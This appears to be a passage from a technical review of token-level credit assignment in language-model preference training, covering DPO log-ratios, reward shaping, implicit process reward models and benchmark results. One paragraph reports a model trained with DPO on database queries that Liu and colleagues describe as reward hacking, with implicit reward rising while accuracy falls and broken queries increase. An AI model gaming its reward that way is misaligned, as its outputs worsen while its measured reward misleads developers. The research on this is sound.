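The soft and ordinary advantages differ because the penalty stops the policy from always choosing the best token. A good token is therefore better than the policy's average, and its soft advantage is positive. The difference shrinks as the penalty weight $\beta$ decreases. At $\beta = 0.1$, the soft advantages are 0.069 for A, −0.861 for B, 0.069 for X after A and −1.931 for Y after A.

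The scores also depend on the reference model. Suppose it already writes X after A 90% of the time, while the rewards and the raters stay the same. At $\beta = 1$, X's score falls from 0.566 to 0.090, and A's rises from 0.194 to 0.355. So a good token may score low only because the reference model was already likely to write it.

At every state, the log-ratios weighted by the reference probabilities average $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is never positive and is zero only where the two models agree. After A, for example, the average of 0.566 and −1.434 is −0.434. Developers often build the reference model by first training it on the preferred responses alone. Preferred responses then look like samples from the reference model, so their average score should fall during DPO, even while the gap over the rejected responses widens. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) derived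 this result and observed it in a model they trained to summarise Reddit posts. The fall had puzzled people who expected DPO to make preferred answers more likely.

### Potential-based shaping and Theorem 1

A token's reward and its log-ratio differ only by a change in value. Ng, Harada and Russell studied changes of this kind in 1999. They proved that adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and is called a potential. The sum of the added terms depends only on the first and last states.

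Rafailov and colleagues (2024) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a potential. Their Theorem 1 states that every reward function in the token-level Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of the form $\beta\log\pi - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Knox and colleagues, among others, had already shown that using advantages as rewards preserves the best policy. Theorem 1 adds that this also preserves the predicted preferences.

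That addition depends on the previous section's conditions that the answers share a prompt and are finished. If developers cut the answers off after one token and run DPO on A against B, the loss uses scores of 0.194 for A and −0.240 for B. It then predicts that people prefer A 61% of the time, which is between the return model's 50% and ordinary regret's 73%. DPO is therefore a soft regret model on unfinished answers, even if the developers didn't intend to use one.

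Shaping also explains why, in the Q-function reading, a single logit is a partly arbitrary measure of a token's worth. Adding 1 to the Q-values of both tokens after A changes no probability, because the softmax depends only on differences. But it raises the soft value after A from 1.434 to 2.434, and the matching rewards become −1 for A, 3 for X after A and 1 for Y after A. AX still totals 2 and AY still totals 0. The log-ratio is unaffected by this shift because it is computed from probabilities.

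### What whole-response labels determine

Labels on whole answers can't show where the rewards fell. Suppose that A earns 2 immediately, B earns 1, and Y after A earns −2. This layout from the previous section has the same four totals. The soft value after A drops from 1.434 to −0.566, but the advantage of A is still 2 − 0.566 − 1.240 = 0.194, and all the other log-ratios stay the same. A log-ratio therefore can't show whether a good opening earned reward itself or only led to reward later.

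It is still a definite number, though. If the rewards of all the responses are fixed up to a constant for the prompt, the best policy is unique, and so is the probability it gives each token. At every state those probabilities must add up to 1, which for a log-ratio score $\hat r$ means

$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat r(s,a)/\beta} = 1.$$

After A, the scores 0.566 and −1.434 pass this test: $(e^{0.566} + e^{-1.434})/2 = 1$. The original rewards of 2 and 0 give 4.19, so they fail. Only one of the equivalent ways to spread the reward over tokens passes at every state, and DPO converges to it.

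A separately trained reward model doesn't have to pass any such test. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give an unfinished one any score. They were examining guided decoding, which takes less compute than training the language model. The language model stays frozen, and a reward model adjusts its next-token probabilities as it writes. In their extreme case, the reward model scores every unfinished text at zero, so the language model writes without guidance until the last token. In the tree, such a system would pick A and B equally often and write AX 44% of the time, instead of 53.4%.

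Their remedy is to train the reward model on unfinished responses too. People find it hard to compare fragments, so each fragment gets the label of the response it came from. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the resulting scores predict how often a response that begins one way beats a response that begins another way. These scores are useful, but they differ from DPO's log-ratios. Suppose the continuations in the training data were chosen by coin flip. Answers starting with A would beat answers starting with B 73% of the time when they ended in X and 27% when they ended in Y, so A and B would tie overall. DPO's log-ratios favour A because they depend on what the policy would write next, which is usually X.

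### How far the data go

Uniqueness requires fixing the relative reward of every response. The four answers in the tree have three independent reward differences, so unlimited labels on three pairs are enough, as long as the pairs link all four answers (for example, AX with AY, BX with BY, and AX with BX). Real text has far too many possible answers to link this way, and most never appear in any pair.

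The tree also shows what happens when data are missing. Suppose we have unlimited labels, but they all compare AX with BX, and 73% favour AX. We train a toy model with a separate logit for each choice in the tree, using the DPO loss and small steps, starting from the coin-flip reference.

| Token | Score after labels on one pair | Score when every reward is known |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.277 | 0.194 |
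| B | −0.385 | −0.240 |
| X after A | 0.141 | 0.566 |
| Y after A | −0.164 | −1.434 |
| X after B | −0.196 | 0 |

The toy model fits its labels perfectly, since AX and BX still differ by 1 after rounding. But it wrongly gives most of the credit to the opening, although X is what made the answer good, and it wrongly gives X some of the blame when X follows B.

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) show that each DPO step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same weight on both. The weight is larger when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. Every token in the preferred response therefore gets the same coefficient, as it would in REINFORCE, and tokens can differ in credit only through other effects, such as updates that cancel. When two responses begin with the same words, the updates for those words cancel, so comparing AX with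 AY changes only the probabilities of X and Y. A filler phrase that appears about as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones is made more and less likely by about the same amount. But exact repeats are rare beyond the first few words of real text, so most of this cancelling depends on the network generalizing across similar passages.

The network may have to fill in hundreds of token scores from each verdict. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer database questions with worked solutions. They used 1,546 pairs, labelled by an automatic check of whether the final query returned the right data. Each pair contained two solutions of roughly 400 tokens, so 1,546 verdicts had to shape about 1.2 million token scores. Liu and colleagues claim only that DPO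 can pass the reward on to key tokens "to some extent". They cite Rafailov and colleagues, who coloured the tokens of a few summaries by their scores and found that planted mistakes stood out. *T-REG* (2024) says that token scores often lack direct guidance and proposes an extra training term to correct them.

*TokenRatio* (2026) objects more broadly that language models write token by token while most preference objectives treat a completion as indivisible. It adds that even token-level variants such as TDPO still fit a Bradley-Terry model of whole responses and differ mainly in how they spread the signal. This is accurate, but the second derivation of DPO weakens it as a criticism, because with enough data the policy that best fits whole-response labels is already the best policy at each token. The criticism has more weight when data are limited, because a method that spreads the signal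 differently will then produce a different model. *TokenRatio*'s own method also learns only from whole-response comparisons, so any improvement in how it assigns credit must come from its assumptions about tokens.

### Is a response's reward a sum?

In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) state this theory as a theorem for their method, SePO, which uses DPO scores to choose which tokens to train on. They assume that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. Using the same steps as Rafailov and colleagues, they prove that DPO finds "another reward function" that divides the response's reward among its tokens in proportion to their log-ratios.

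The assumption looks strong because readers don't obviously judge an answer by adding up scores for its words. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) lists an average and a soft maximum as alternatives to a sum, partly because a sum tends to favour longer answers when all token rewards are positive.

The assumption that a response's score is the sum of its token rewards is harmless in the token-level decision process, because a token's reward may depend on all the text before it. The whole score can go on the last token, where the state contains everything else. Or each token can earn the change it causes in a running score, so that even an average becomes a sum. The assumption is therefore compatible with any rater's scores. The split into tokens doesn't need it anyway, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its token log-ratios however raters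 judge responses. The assumption would matter if a method required a token to be worth the same wherever it appeared.

In the claim that the split "marks the contribution of each action given the current state", the last four words are important, because a token's contribution can be zero when the state is already bad.

Suppose an answer has two sentences, each either right or wrong, and the reference model gets each one right half the time. A strict rater gives 2 to an answer with no errors and 0 to any other. A lenient rater gives 1 for each correct sentence. If we treat each sentence as a single token and set $\beta = 1$, the scores are as follows.

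| Sentence | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| First, right | 0.479 | 0.380 |
| First, wrong | −0.954 | −0.620 |
| Second, right, after a right one | 0.566 | 0.380 |
| Second, wrong, after a right one | −1.434 | −0.620 |
| Second, right, after a wrong one | 0 | 0.380 |
| Second, wrong, after a wrong one | 0 | −0.620 |

Under the strict rater, a wrong first sentence lowers the reward by 0.954. The second sentence then has no effect on the reward, whether it is right or wrong, because the answer has already lost all its reward. The lenient rater penalizes every error equally. Both rewards are sums over tokens, so the theorem covers both.

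A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a sentence is true. Searching a rejected answer for its lowest-scoring tokens, as SePO does, would find the first error but could miss the second. The strict rater resembles the automatic labels common in mathematics and programming, where one mistake makes the whole solution wrong. With such labels, the best policy after a wrong first sentence is the reference model, which makes another error half the time. The objective doesn't train the policy to recover, although a real network may make fewer errors there because of what it learned from answers that began well.

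## Measurement: what token scores inside trained models mean

An ordinary reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training constrains only the last one. A DPO model gives every token a log-ratio, which would be a soft advantage with unlimited data. Only experiments can show what either number means in a model trained on limited data. Most of these experiments test whether the score of an unfinished answer predicts the verdict on the finished one.

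### Ordinary reward models halfway through an answer

Nikulkov built ordinary reward models from seven language models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. He trained them on 90% of a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. At the last token, the preferred response had the higher score in 84 to 94% of the test pairs. At the midpoint of each response, it had the higher score in 48 to 60% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Only the two largest models reached 60%.

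The scores also varied erratically from one token to the next. In the reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change was 9.18, a typical jump of about 3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 3-point gap between two finished answers corresponds to a 95% preference for the higher-scoring one.

The first half of an answer contains enough information for a better guess. When trained with a different loss, the largest model picked the preferred response from first halves 88.9% of the time.

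### Training every token to predict the final score

Nikulkov keeps the Bradley-Terry loss at the last token and adds two terms. Write $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the score at the end. The terms are

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K}\big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient". Training treats the number inside the brackets as fixed, so the earlier score moves towards the later one, not the other way round.

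In the two-token tree, AX is worth 2, AY is worth 0, and BX and BY are each worth 1. Suppose X and Y follow A equally often in the training data. The lookahead term then pulls the score after A towards 2 half the time and towards 0 the other half. Squared error is smallest at the average, so the score settles at 1.

The smoothness term brings each score to the expected final score given the text so far, working back from the end one token at a time. The second-last score settles at the average of the last scores that can follow it, and the score before that settles at the average of those averages. Nikulkov proves that each term, taken alone, is smallest when every score equals this expected final score. For the smoothness term, the proof depends on the stop-gradient. Without it, both neighbouring scores would receive gradients, and each score would settle halfway between the score before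 it and the expected score after it.

The reward model now predicts expected future reward, which makes it a value function. It averages over the continuations in the data, whereas the earlier examples assumed the best continuation. The change in score at a token therefore estimates that token's advantage over the average alternative. In the tree, X after A gets 2 − 1 = +1 and Y gets −1. The two terms match the standard ways of training PPO's value model. Monte Carlo learning compares each prediction with the final reward, and temporal-difference learning compares it with the next prediction.

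These numbers depend on how likely each continuation is. If X followed A nine times out of ten in the data, the score after A would be 1.8, and X would get only +0.2. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities, so the correct scores change during training even if human preferences stay the same.

Training also uses the reward model's own final score as an approximation of the response's true reward, which nobody observes. If that score is wrong, the model learns to predict the wrong number at earlier tokens.

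Maystre and colleagues had proposed a similar method, TC-λ, for classifying text in 2025, and Nikulkov adapted it to preference pairs as a comparison. In TC-λ, the target for each token is a mixture of the later scores, giving less weight to more distant ones. TC-λ falls between Nikulkov's two terms.

The table shows how often each model gave the preferred response the higher score, in percent.

| Starting model | Ordinary, halfway | Ordinary, end | TC-λ, halfway | Nikulkov, halfway | Nikulkov, end |
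|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 83.9 | 52.6 | 63.5 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 86.5 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 90.3 | 64.5 | 78.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 90.3 | 62.0 | 74.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 92.6 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 93.2 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 93.5 | – | 88.9 | 93.6 |

Accuracy at the end barely changes. Accuracy halfway improves in every model, but by only 5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, and two models with 8 billion parameters end up 10 points apart. At 14 billion, TC-λ comes within 3 points of Nikulkov's method, so most of the gain there seems to come from supervising every token, which both methods do.

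The added terms need small weights. With only the lookahead term, at a weight of 0.01, halfway accuracy in the Llama model rose from 53.4% to 77.9% and accuracy at the end did not fall. At a weight of 1, accuracy at the end fell from 92.6% to 72.8%, apparently because a strong pull towards the final score makes that score less accurate.

Nikulkov also checked whether the scores are expectations. On average, the early scores of preferred responses were too low and those of rejected responses too high, but even sound forecasts show this pattern when they are sorted by the eventual winner. A stricter check is whether the remaining change in score is unrelated to the current score, as it should be for expectations. The two were positively correlated, so responses that scored high partway tended to rise further. The scores are therefore spread too narrowly, and Nikulkov concludes that they only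 approximate expectations.

Unfamiliar data reduced the accuracy of halfway scores about as much as that of final scores. For a Llama model trained on Nikulkov's main dataset, accuracy halfway through a response fell from about 84.6% on that dataset to 58.0% on an older set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy at the end of a response fell from 92.1% to 62.6%.

In one example where the token scores work, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers has 10 where 8 belongs. The new model's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right, while the ordinary model's scores jump about throughout. In another example, "It is Rome", given in answer to a question about the capital of Italy, loses points on the first two words and gains sharply on the third.

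### Finding the wrong step in a solution

ProcessBench is a more systematic test. It contains mathematical solutions split into steps, and annotators marked the first mistake in each flawed one. A scorer must identify that step or judge the solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer that finds a mistake in every solution gets 0. Accuracies of 60% and 36%, for example, give an F1 score of 45%.

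Process reward models score intermediate steps. Developers usually train them on labels for every step, which are expensive. Nikulkov trained his Llama model on mathematical solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right, and it averaged 44.9. The best model with step labels has 72 billion parameters and averaged 78.3. Size accounts for little of this gap, because a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family as the best model scored 73.5. Step labels don't guarantee a good result, though, since two Llama models of the same size as Nikulkov's, trained on other step labels, scored 28.4 and 26.6.

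The model averaged 44.9, but it scored 68.9 on school problems and 28.3 on the hardest competition problems. To classify a step, Nikulkov compared the score at its end with the score at the end of the previous step. Following the benchmark's procedure, he chose the rule and threshold that worked best on the school problems, so the score on those problems is somewhat inflated.

### One model for reward and value

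If a reward model is also a value function, PPO doesn't need a separate value model. Nikulkov tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. In one, the frozen reward model supplied both the rewards and the values. In the other, he added a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) to the frozen model and trained only the adapter.

Both versions cut peak memory by 27%, from about 75 to 55 gigabytes. The frozen version also shortened each training step by 19%, while the LoRA version lengthened it by 2%.

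Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the quality of answers to 1,000 prompts from the LoRA version and from ordinary PPO. It saw each pair twice, with the order swapped. The LoRA version won 33.7% of the comparisons and ordinary PPO won 34.3% (p = 0.85). Another 9.2% were ties, and in 22.8% the verdict changed with the order. A test of this size would probably miss a difference of less than about 5 points. For the frozen version, which gives the full savings, the evidence on quality comes from a separate reward model, which scored it about the same as ordinary PPO.

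This result gives little evidence about whether the token scores assign credit correctly. Nikulkov used a PPO setting in which each token's coefficient is the final score minus the value predicted before that token. Subtracting a number that depends only on the earlier text leaves the average update unchanged, as explained in the first section, so even a poor value model would push the policy in the right direction on average, with more noise. The experiment does show that the new scores reduce noise about as well as a value model trained for the purpose. They do so from the start, while an ordinary value model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate.

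### Early evidence from DPO models

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues supported their token-level theory of DPO with three observations, all from a 2.8-billion-parameter model they trained to summarise Reddit posts.

The best-known example is a summary of a post about a job interview. The poster had asked for 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the summary to describe an offer of 250,000 for a management position, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The false tokens stood out for both errors, even though the second came after the first, and the scores of the other tokens hardly changed.

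So labels on whole summaries can sometimes produce a score that picks out single tokens. The researchers call this evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. A few coloured summaries can't show how often the method works. The errors in these summaries also contradict the post outright, so they are an easier test than mistakes that read naturally.

The second observation concerns search. Under the theory, the text with the highest probability is also the text with the best reward after the penalty. For the first $K$ tokens of an answer,

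$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\big[r_t + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big] + V^*(s_K) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t).$$

For AX in the tree, with $\beta = 1$, the left side is 2 − 1.386 = 0.614. The right side is 1.240 plus the logarithm of 53.4%, which is the same number up to rounding. Because the prompt's value is fixed, searching for probable text amounts to searching for text with high reward.

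Rafailov and colleagues looked for it with beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step instead of one. They had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with the human-preferred ones for 256 prompts. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell.

The theory predicts this improvement, but beam search long predates preference training and can also help a model trained without comparisons. To attribute the gain to preferences, one would have to run the same search on the reference model. The overlong summaries are more informative because they suggest that the learned reward is wrong about the highest-scoring texts. The experiment tests the probability of whole texts, so it can't show which tokens deserved the credit.

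Third, the implicit rewards of preferred responses fall, as the previous section derived. When the researchers did not first train the reference model on those responses, the average showed no clear trend and the scores of preferred responses stayed above zero. This agrees with the formula, but the formula holds for any model that moves away from the reference, for better or worse, so the fall isn't evidence that the token scores are right.

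A matching formula matters for interpreting a later experiment by Liu and colleagues, who trained models to write database queries. When the training data contained only queries, without worked reasoning, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose and then fell during DPO, while the implicit reward for its own outputs kept rising. The share of its queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. When the data included worked reasoning, accuracy and implicit reward levelled off together.

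Liu and colleagues describe the first pattern as reward hacking, in which the model exploits errors in its own reward. But by definition, the average implicit reward of a model's own samples is $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. In the tree, that average is 0.222, the same as the penalty. The rising curve therefore shows first of all that the model kept moving away from where it started. The accuracy and the broken queries show that this movement did harm. In one of those queries, a wrong token that never occurred in the training data had an exceptionally high score.

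### The implicit process reward model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, put the DPO score to practical use. They train a log-ratio on labels for whole responses, then score any partial answer by adding up its token log-ratios. A step's score is the change in this sum over the step. They call the result an implicit process reward model. The method works with the DPO loss and with others, including one that needs only a right-or-wrong label for each response.

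They prove that the score of an unfinished answer $y_{\le t}$ is

$$q_t = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}\big],$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of a finished answer. This is a kind of average over the ways in which the reference model would finish the text, weighted towards the good ones. In the tree with $\beta = 1$, AX has an implicit reward of 0.760 and AY has −1.240. The exponentials average 1.214, whose logarithm is 0.194, the log-ratio of A. The ordinary average would be −0.240 and the maximum 0.760. A large $\beta$ brings $q_t$ close to the average, and a small one brings it close to the maximum.

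Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that their score should be more accurate than the usual automatic labels for steps. Those labels record either the share of sampled completions that succeed or whether any succeeds. The first underestimates a step's value when the sampling model is weak, and the second overestimates it, so a score between the two could avoid both errors.

But the formula holds for any two language models, trained or not, because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1. It guarantees that the score of an unfinished answer is consistent with the model's own scores for finished ones, even if those scores are wrong. An ordinary reward model has to learn this consistency through extra loss terms like Nikulkov's.

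The experiments used 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. To test a scorer, Yuan and colleagues had three other models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems and kept the solution whose worst step scored highest. Across the nine settings, the DPO version picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average. Their version of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling completions, reached 47.8% and needed about 39 times as much computation as the implicit version that used the least. A version trained with the KTO loss instead of DPO reached only 45.7%.

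Additional step labels did not help. The average across the nine settings was 50.1% with them and 50.4% without. The team warns against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and a better training method might have made use of them.

Two other results complicate the picture. The reference model's own probabilities, with no reward training at all, picked a correct solution 45.8% of the time. Taking a single solution from each of the three writers would succeed 39.1% of the time on average. So more than half of the improvement, 6.7 points out of 11.3, was available without any of the labels. (The reference model had already been through preference training at Meta, so its probabilities may reflect some preferences.)

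The other result is that the DPO version, the best scorer, solved 25.8% of the test problems, while its reference model solved 45.2%. The KTO version, the worst scorer, solved 46.6%. In the theory of the previous section, the same probabilities supply both the token scores and the best policy, so a DPO model with accurate scores should also write better solutions than its reference model, at least once the penalty is counted. A model can apparently rank other models' solutions well while its probabilities are badly wrong for the text it writes itself.

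### Implicit and explicit scores compared

Nikulkov also trained implicit process reward models on his preference pairs, using the DPO loss. The table gives their accuracy on the held-out pairs, in percent. The last two columns give overall scores on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models that covers areas including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety.

| Starting model | Implicit, halfway | Implicit, end | Implicit, RewardBench 2 | Ordinary, RewardBench 2 |
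|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 73.6 | 78.2 | 35.5 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.3 | 79.8 | 42.1 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 83.3 | 51.0 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.8 | 83.0 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 84.4 | 52.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.7 | 83.4 | 54.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.3 | 82.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |

Halfway through an answer, the implicit model beats Nikulkov's own method by 10 points at 0.6 billion parameters and by 18 at 1.7 billion, but trails it by 11 at 32 billion. At the end of an answer, it is worse than even the ordinary reward model at every size, by 6 to 11 points. Its accuracy hardly improves beyond 4 billion parameters, while the other methods keep improving. Some of the difference may come from the training set-up. Nikulkov trained the implicit models with a learning rate 20 times lower and with different software, because DPO training was unstable in the first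 package.

On mathematics with outcome labels, though, the implicit model came close to Nikulkov's own method in his ProcessBench comparison, scoring 43.2 against 44.9. The DPO model's probabilities alone, without the reference model, scored 42.8. In theory, dividing by the reference makes the log-ratio an advantage function, but on this test it added only 0.4 points.

Other researchers have studied why the implicit scores are less reliable on unfamiliar data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) is an early example. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit models with explicit ones, which compute the score with a linear layer on top of the network. Even when the two shared the same data, loss and starting model and differed only in how they computed the reward, the implicit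 models generalised worse, especially on data unlike their training set. Razin and colleagues attribute this to heavier reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens, and report evidence against other explanations.

This could happen because the probabilities at each position add up to 1, so making one good word more likely takes probability from the alternatives, and its synonyms may be among them. An explicit model doesn't have this constraint and can give two phrasings the same score if the network represents them similarly. Nikulkov's RewardBench 2 figures only partly fit the general claim, because the implicit versions of the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters did better than the ordinary ones. The disadvantage appears only in the two largest models and in Llama.

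Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested the same weakness on reasoning steps. They trained several kinds of reward model on solutions that one language model wrote in a fixed format with tagged steps. The implicit scorers did about as well as the others at choosing among further solutions by the same language model, but worse on ProcessBench, whose solutions have a different format. With a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, an explicit token-level reward model scored 38.2 on ProcessBench, a DPO model 27.8 and an implicit process reward model 25.4. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 45.3, 42.4 and 42.2 respectively.

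Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between training, which constrains only the sum of the log-ratios over a response, and the test, which uses them one step at a time. Many ways of dividing the sum fit the labels equally well, as the previous section showed with labels on a single pair in the tree. Gao and colleagues' remedy resembles Nikulkov's but uses log-ratios. They train the running average of the log-ratios, at every token, to predict whether the solution will be correct. This raised the score to 39.1 in the small model and 45.6 in the large one, so the log-ratio form is usable, at least with this kind of training. The new training used the same kind of whole-response labels, so in the small model the weakness came from the loss that constrained only the sum.

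### Predicting the outcome and finding the fault

Nikulkov's Llama model, trained on general preference data, picked the better response 84.7% of the time when given only the first half of each. On ProcessBench, the same kind of model, also trained on general data, scored 23.7, about half the score of the one trained on mathematics. The change of subject explains part of the drop. The halfway test also doesn't measure whether a model can locate where a response went wrong, so a score that was correct at the first token and then stayed constant would get a perfect result.

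Gao and colleagues found that training a model to choose better among finished solutions can make it worse at locating mistakes. Their small model was better at choosing when training gave more weight to later tokens (46.5% correct, against 43.1% with more weight on early tokens), but better at locating mistakes when early tokens had more weight (40.1 on ProcessBench, against 37.2).

Even a perfect value function would make errors on ProcessBench, because a step that lowers the chance of success need not contain a mistake. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time when it uses substitution and 20% of the time when it uses a long expansion that is also valid. Choosing the expansion lowers the expected reward a lot, but every line of it may be right. Conversely, a mistake that the model nearly always corrects barely lowers the expected reward. Yuan and colleagues note that some researchers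 define "process reward" as the correctness of a step, while others define it by the expected outcome.

When an answer leaves out the main point, no token corresponds to the omission, so the penalty falls on the end token. Nikulkov observed that scores often jump at the end token, because until then the writer could still have added something right or wrong. The penalty is correct as an advantage, since stopping there was the bad choice, but a developer can't tell from it what was missing.

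When a dataset mixes answers from different models, a drop in predicted success at a word can reflect which model wrote the answer rather than any harm the word did. Suppose half the answers come from a strong model that succeeds 70% of the time, and half from a weak one that succeeds 40% of the time. If the weak model always begins with "Well," and the strong one never does, an accurate predictor's estimate of success drops from 55% to 40% at that word, although deleting it would improve nothing. This problem disappears when a single model writes all the answers, because its next words depend only on the text so far. The drop then measures how the word changes that model's own chance of success, and a different model might recover from it.

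Gao and colleagues came close to a direct test of credit, which would change one token and measure the effect on the outcome. They stopped a small model partway through its solutions, took the five most likely next tokens at each stop and let the model finish the solution once from each. Over 2,500 such branches, the score of the text so far predicted success moderately well. A successful branch outscored an unsuccessful one 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The change in score at the new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success.

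That figure is hard to interpret, because one token rarely determines whether a long solution succeeds. Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time and the choice of token typically changes that rate by 2 percentage points. Even a perfect token score would correlate with single outcomes at only about 0.04, and the sampling error with 2,500 branches is about 0.02. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a useless token score from a perfect one. To detect a 2-point difference between two candidate tokens at one place in one solution, a researcher would need roughly 4,200 continuations from each.

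## Training experiments: one reward at the end or rewards along the way

A practical way to test token-level credit is to train a language model on token rewards and see whether its answers improve. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many ways to turn one label per answer into a reward at every token, and most report better models than PPO produces with the usual single reward at the end. Some of these methods change only when the reward arrives, but others also change the total reward an answer gets, so their gains may come from a different goal rather than better credit.

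### One score, paid in three ways

Suppose a reward model gives a four-token answer a score of 2. A developer can assign the whole score to the last token, spread it evenly across all four, or assign most of it to the third.

| Payment | Reward at each token | Reward from each token onward |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Even | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Uneven | 0.2, 0, 1.6, 0.2 | 2, 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 |

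Every row adds up to 2, and the penalty for departing from the reference model is the same in all three. If the three schemes also match in total reward and penalty for every other answer the model could write, any given policy gets the same average under all three, so the best policy is the same too. The 1.6 assigned to the third token doesn't have to reflect its contribution, and a developer could even assign the whole score to the filler words without changing the goal.

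The reward schedule changes the coefficients in the last column, which multiply the update at each token. Under the uneven schedule, the coefficients are below 2 by 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, the total reward the answer had already received before each token. Subtracting a number that depends only on the earlier text leaves the average update unchanged, so the three schedules differ only in how noisy the updates are.

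A perfect value model would remove even that difference. Suppose answers that begin with these two tokens score 1.2 on average. If the whole reward comes at the end, the value model predicts a remaining reward of 1.2, so the third token's coefficient is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. With the uneven rewards, the answer has already received 0.2 and the model predicts 1.0, so the coefficient is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8 again. Rewards along the way can therefore help PPO only while its value model is inaccurate.

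The three reward schedules would no longer be equivalent with discounting, which developers of language models normally leave out. If a reward lost 10% of its value with each token of delay, the first token's return would be 1.46 with the whole reward at the end, 1.72 with the reward spread evenly and 1.64 with it spread unevenly.

### Rewards that depend on later tokens

The argument about updates holds only if the reward at a token does not depend on what the model writes afterwards. Many methods break this condition by reading the finished answer and then dividing its score among the tokens, even though the token rewards add up to the correct total.

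In the two-token tree from earlier sections, AX gets a reward of 2, AY gets 0, and BX and BY get 1 each. Splitting each reward evenly between the two tokens gives 1 to each token of AX and 0 to each token of AY. When the model chooses between X and Y after A, the algorithm counts only the rewards from that point on, which are 1 for X and 0 for Y. The measured difference is therefore 1, while the true difference is 2, because the other half of AX's reward went to A and the algorithm doesn't credit X with a reward that arrived earlier.

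Without the penalty, splitting the score evenly across tokens doesn't change the best policy, because X still beats Y and A still beats B. With the penalty, the trained policy changes. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model chooses each option with equal probability, the policy picks X after A 73% of the time instead of 88%, and writes AX 43% of the time instead of 53%. The distortion is larger in longer answers, because the last of 400 tokens gets 1/400 of the score but its full penalty, as if the penalty there were 400 times heavier. The objective is unchanged because the totals are equal, but the standard algorithms no longer optimise it exactly.

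### Dividing the score of a finished answer

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind. A transformer computes each internal representation by mixing information from different positions, using weights called attention. The method takes the weights that the reward model's last layer uses at the final token, averages them over the layer's parallel attention units, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. Each token's weight is its share of the score, so weights of 10%, 0, 80% and 10% would produce the uneven split above. A mixing setting controls how much of the score is divided this way and how much stays at the end, and the total always equals the original score. The method adds little computation because the reward model has already computed the weights.

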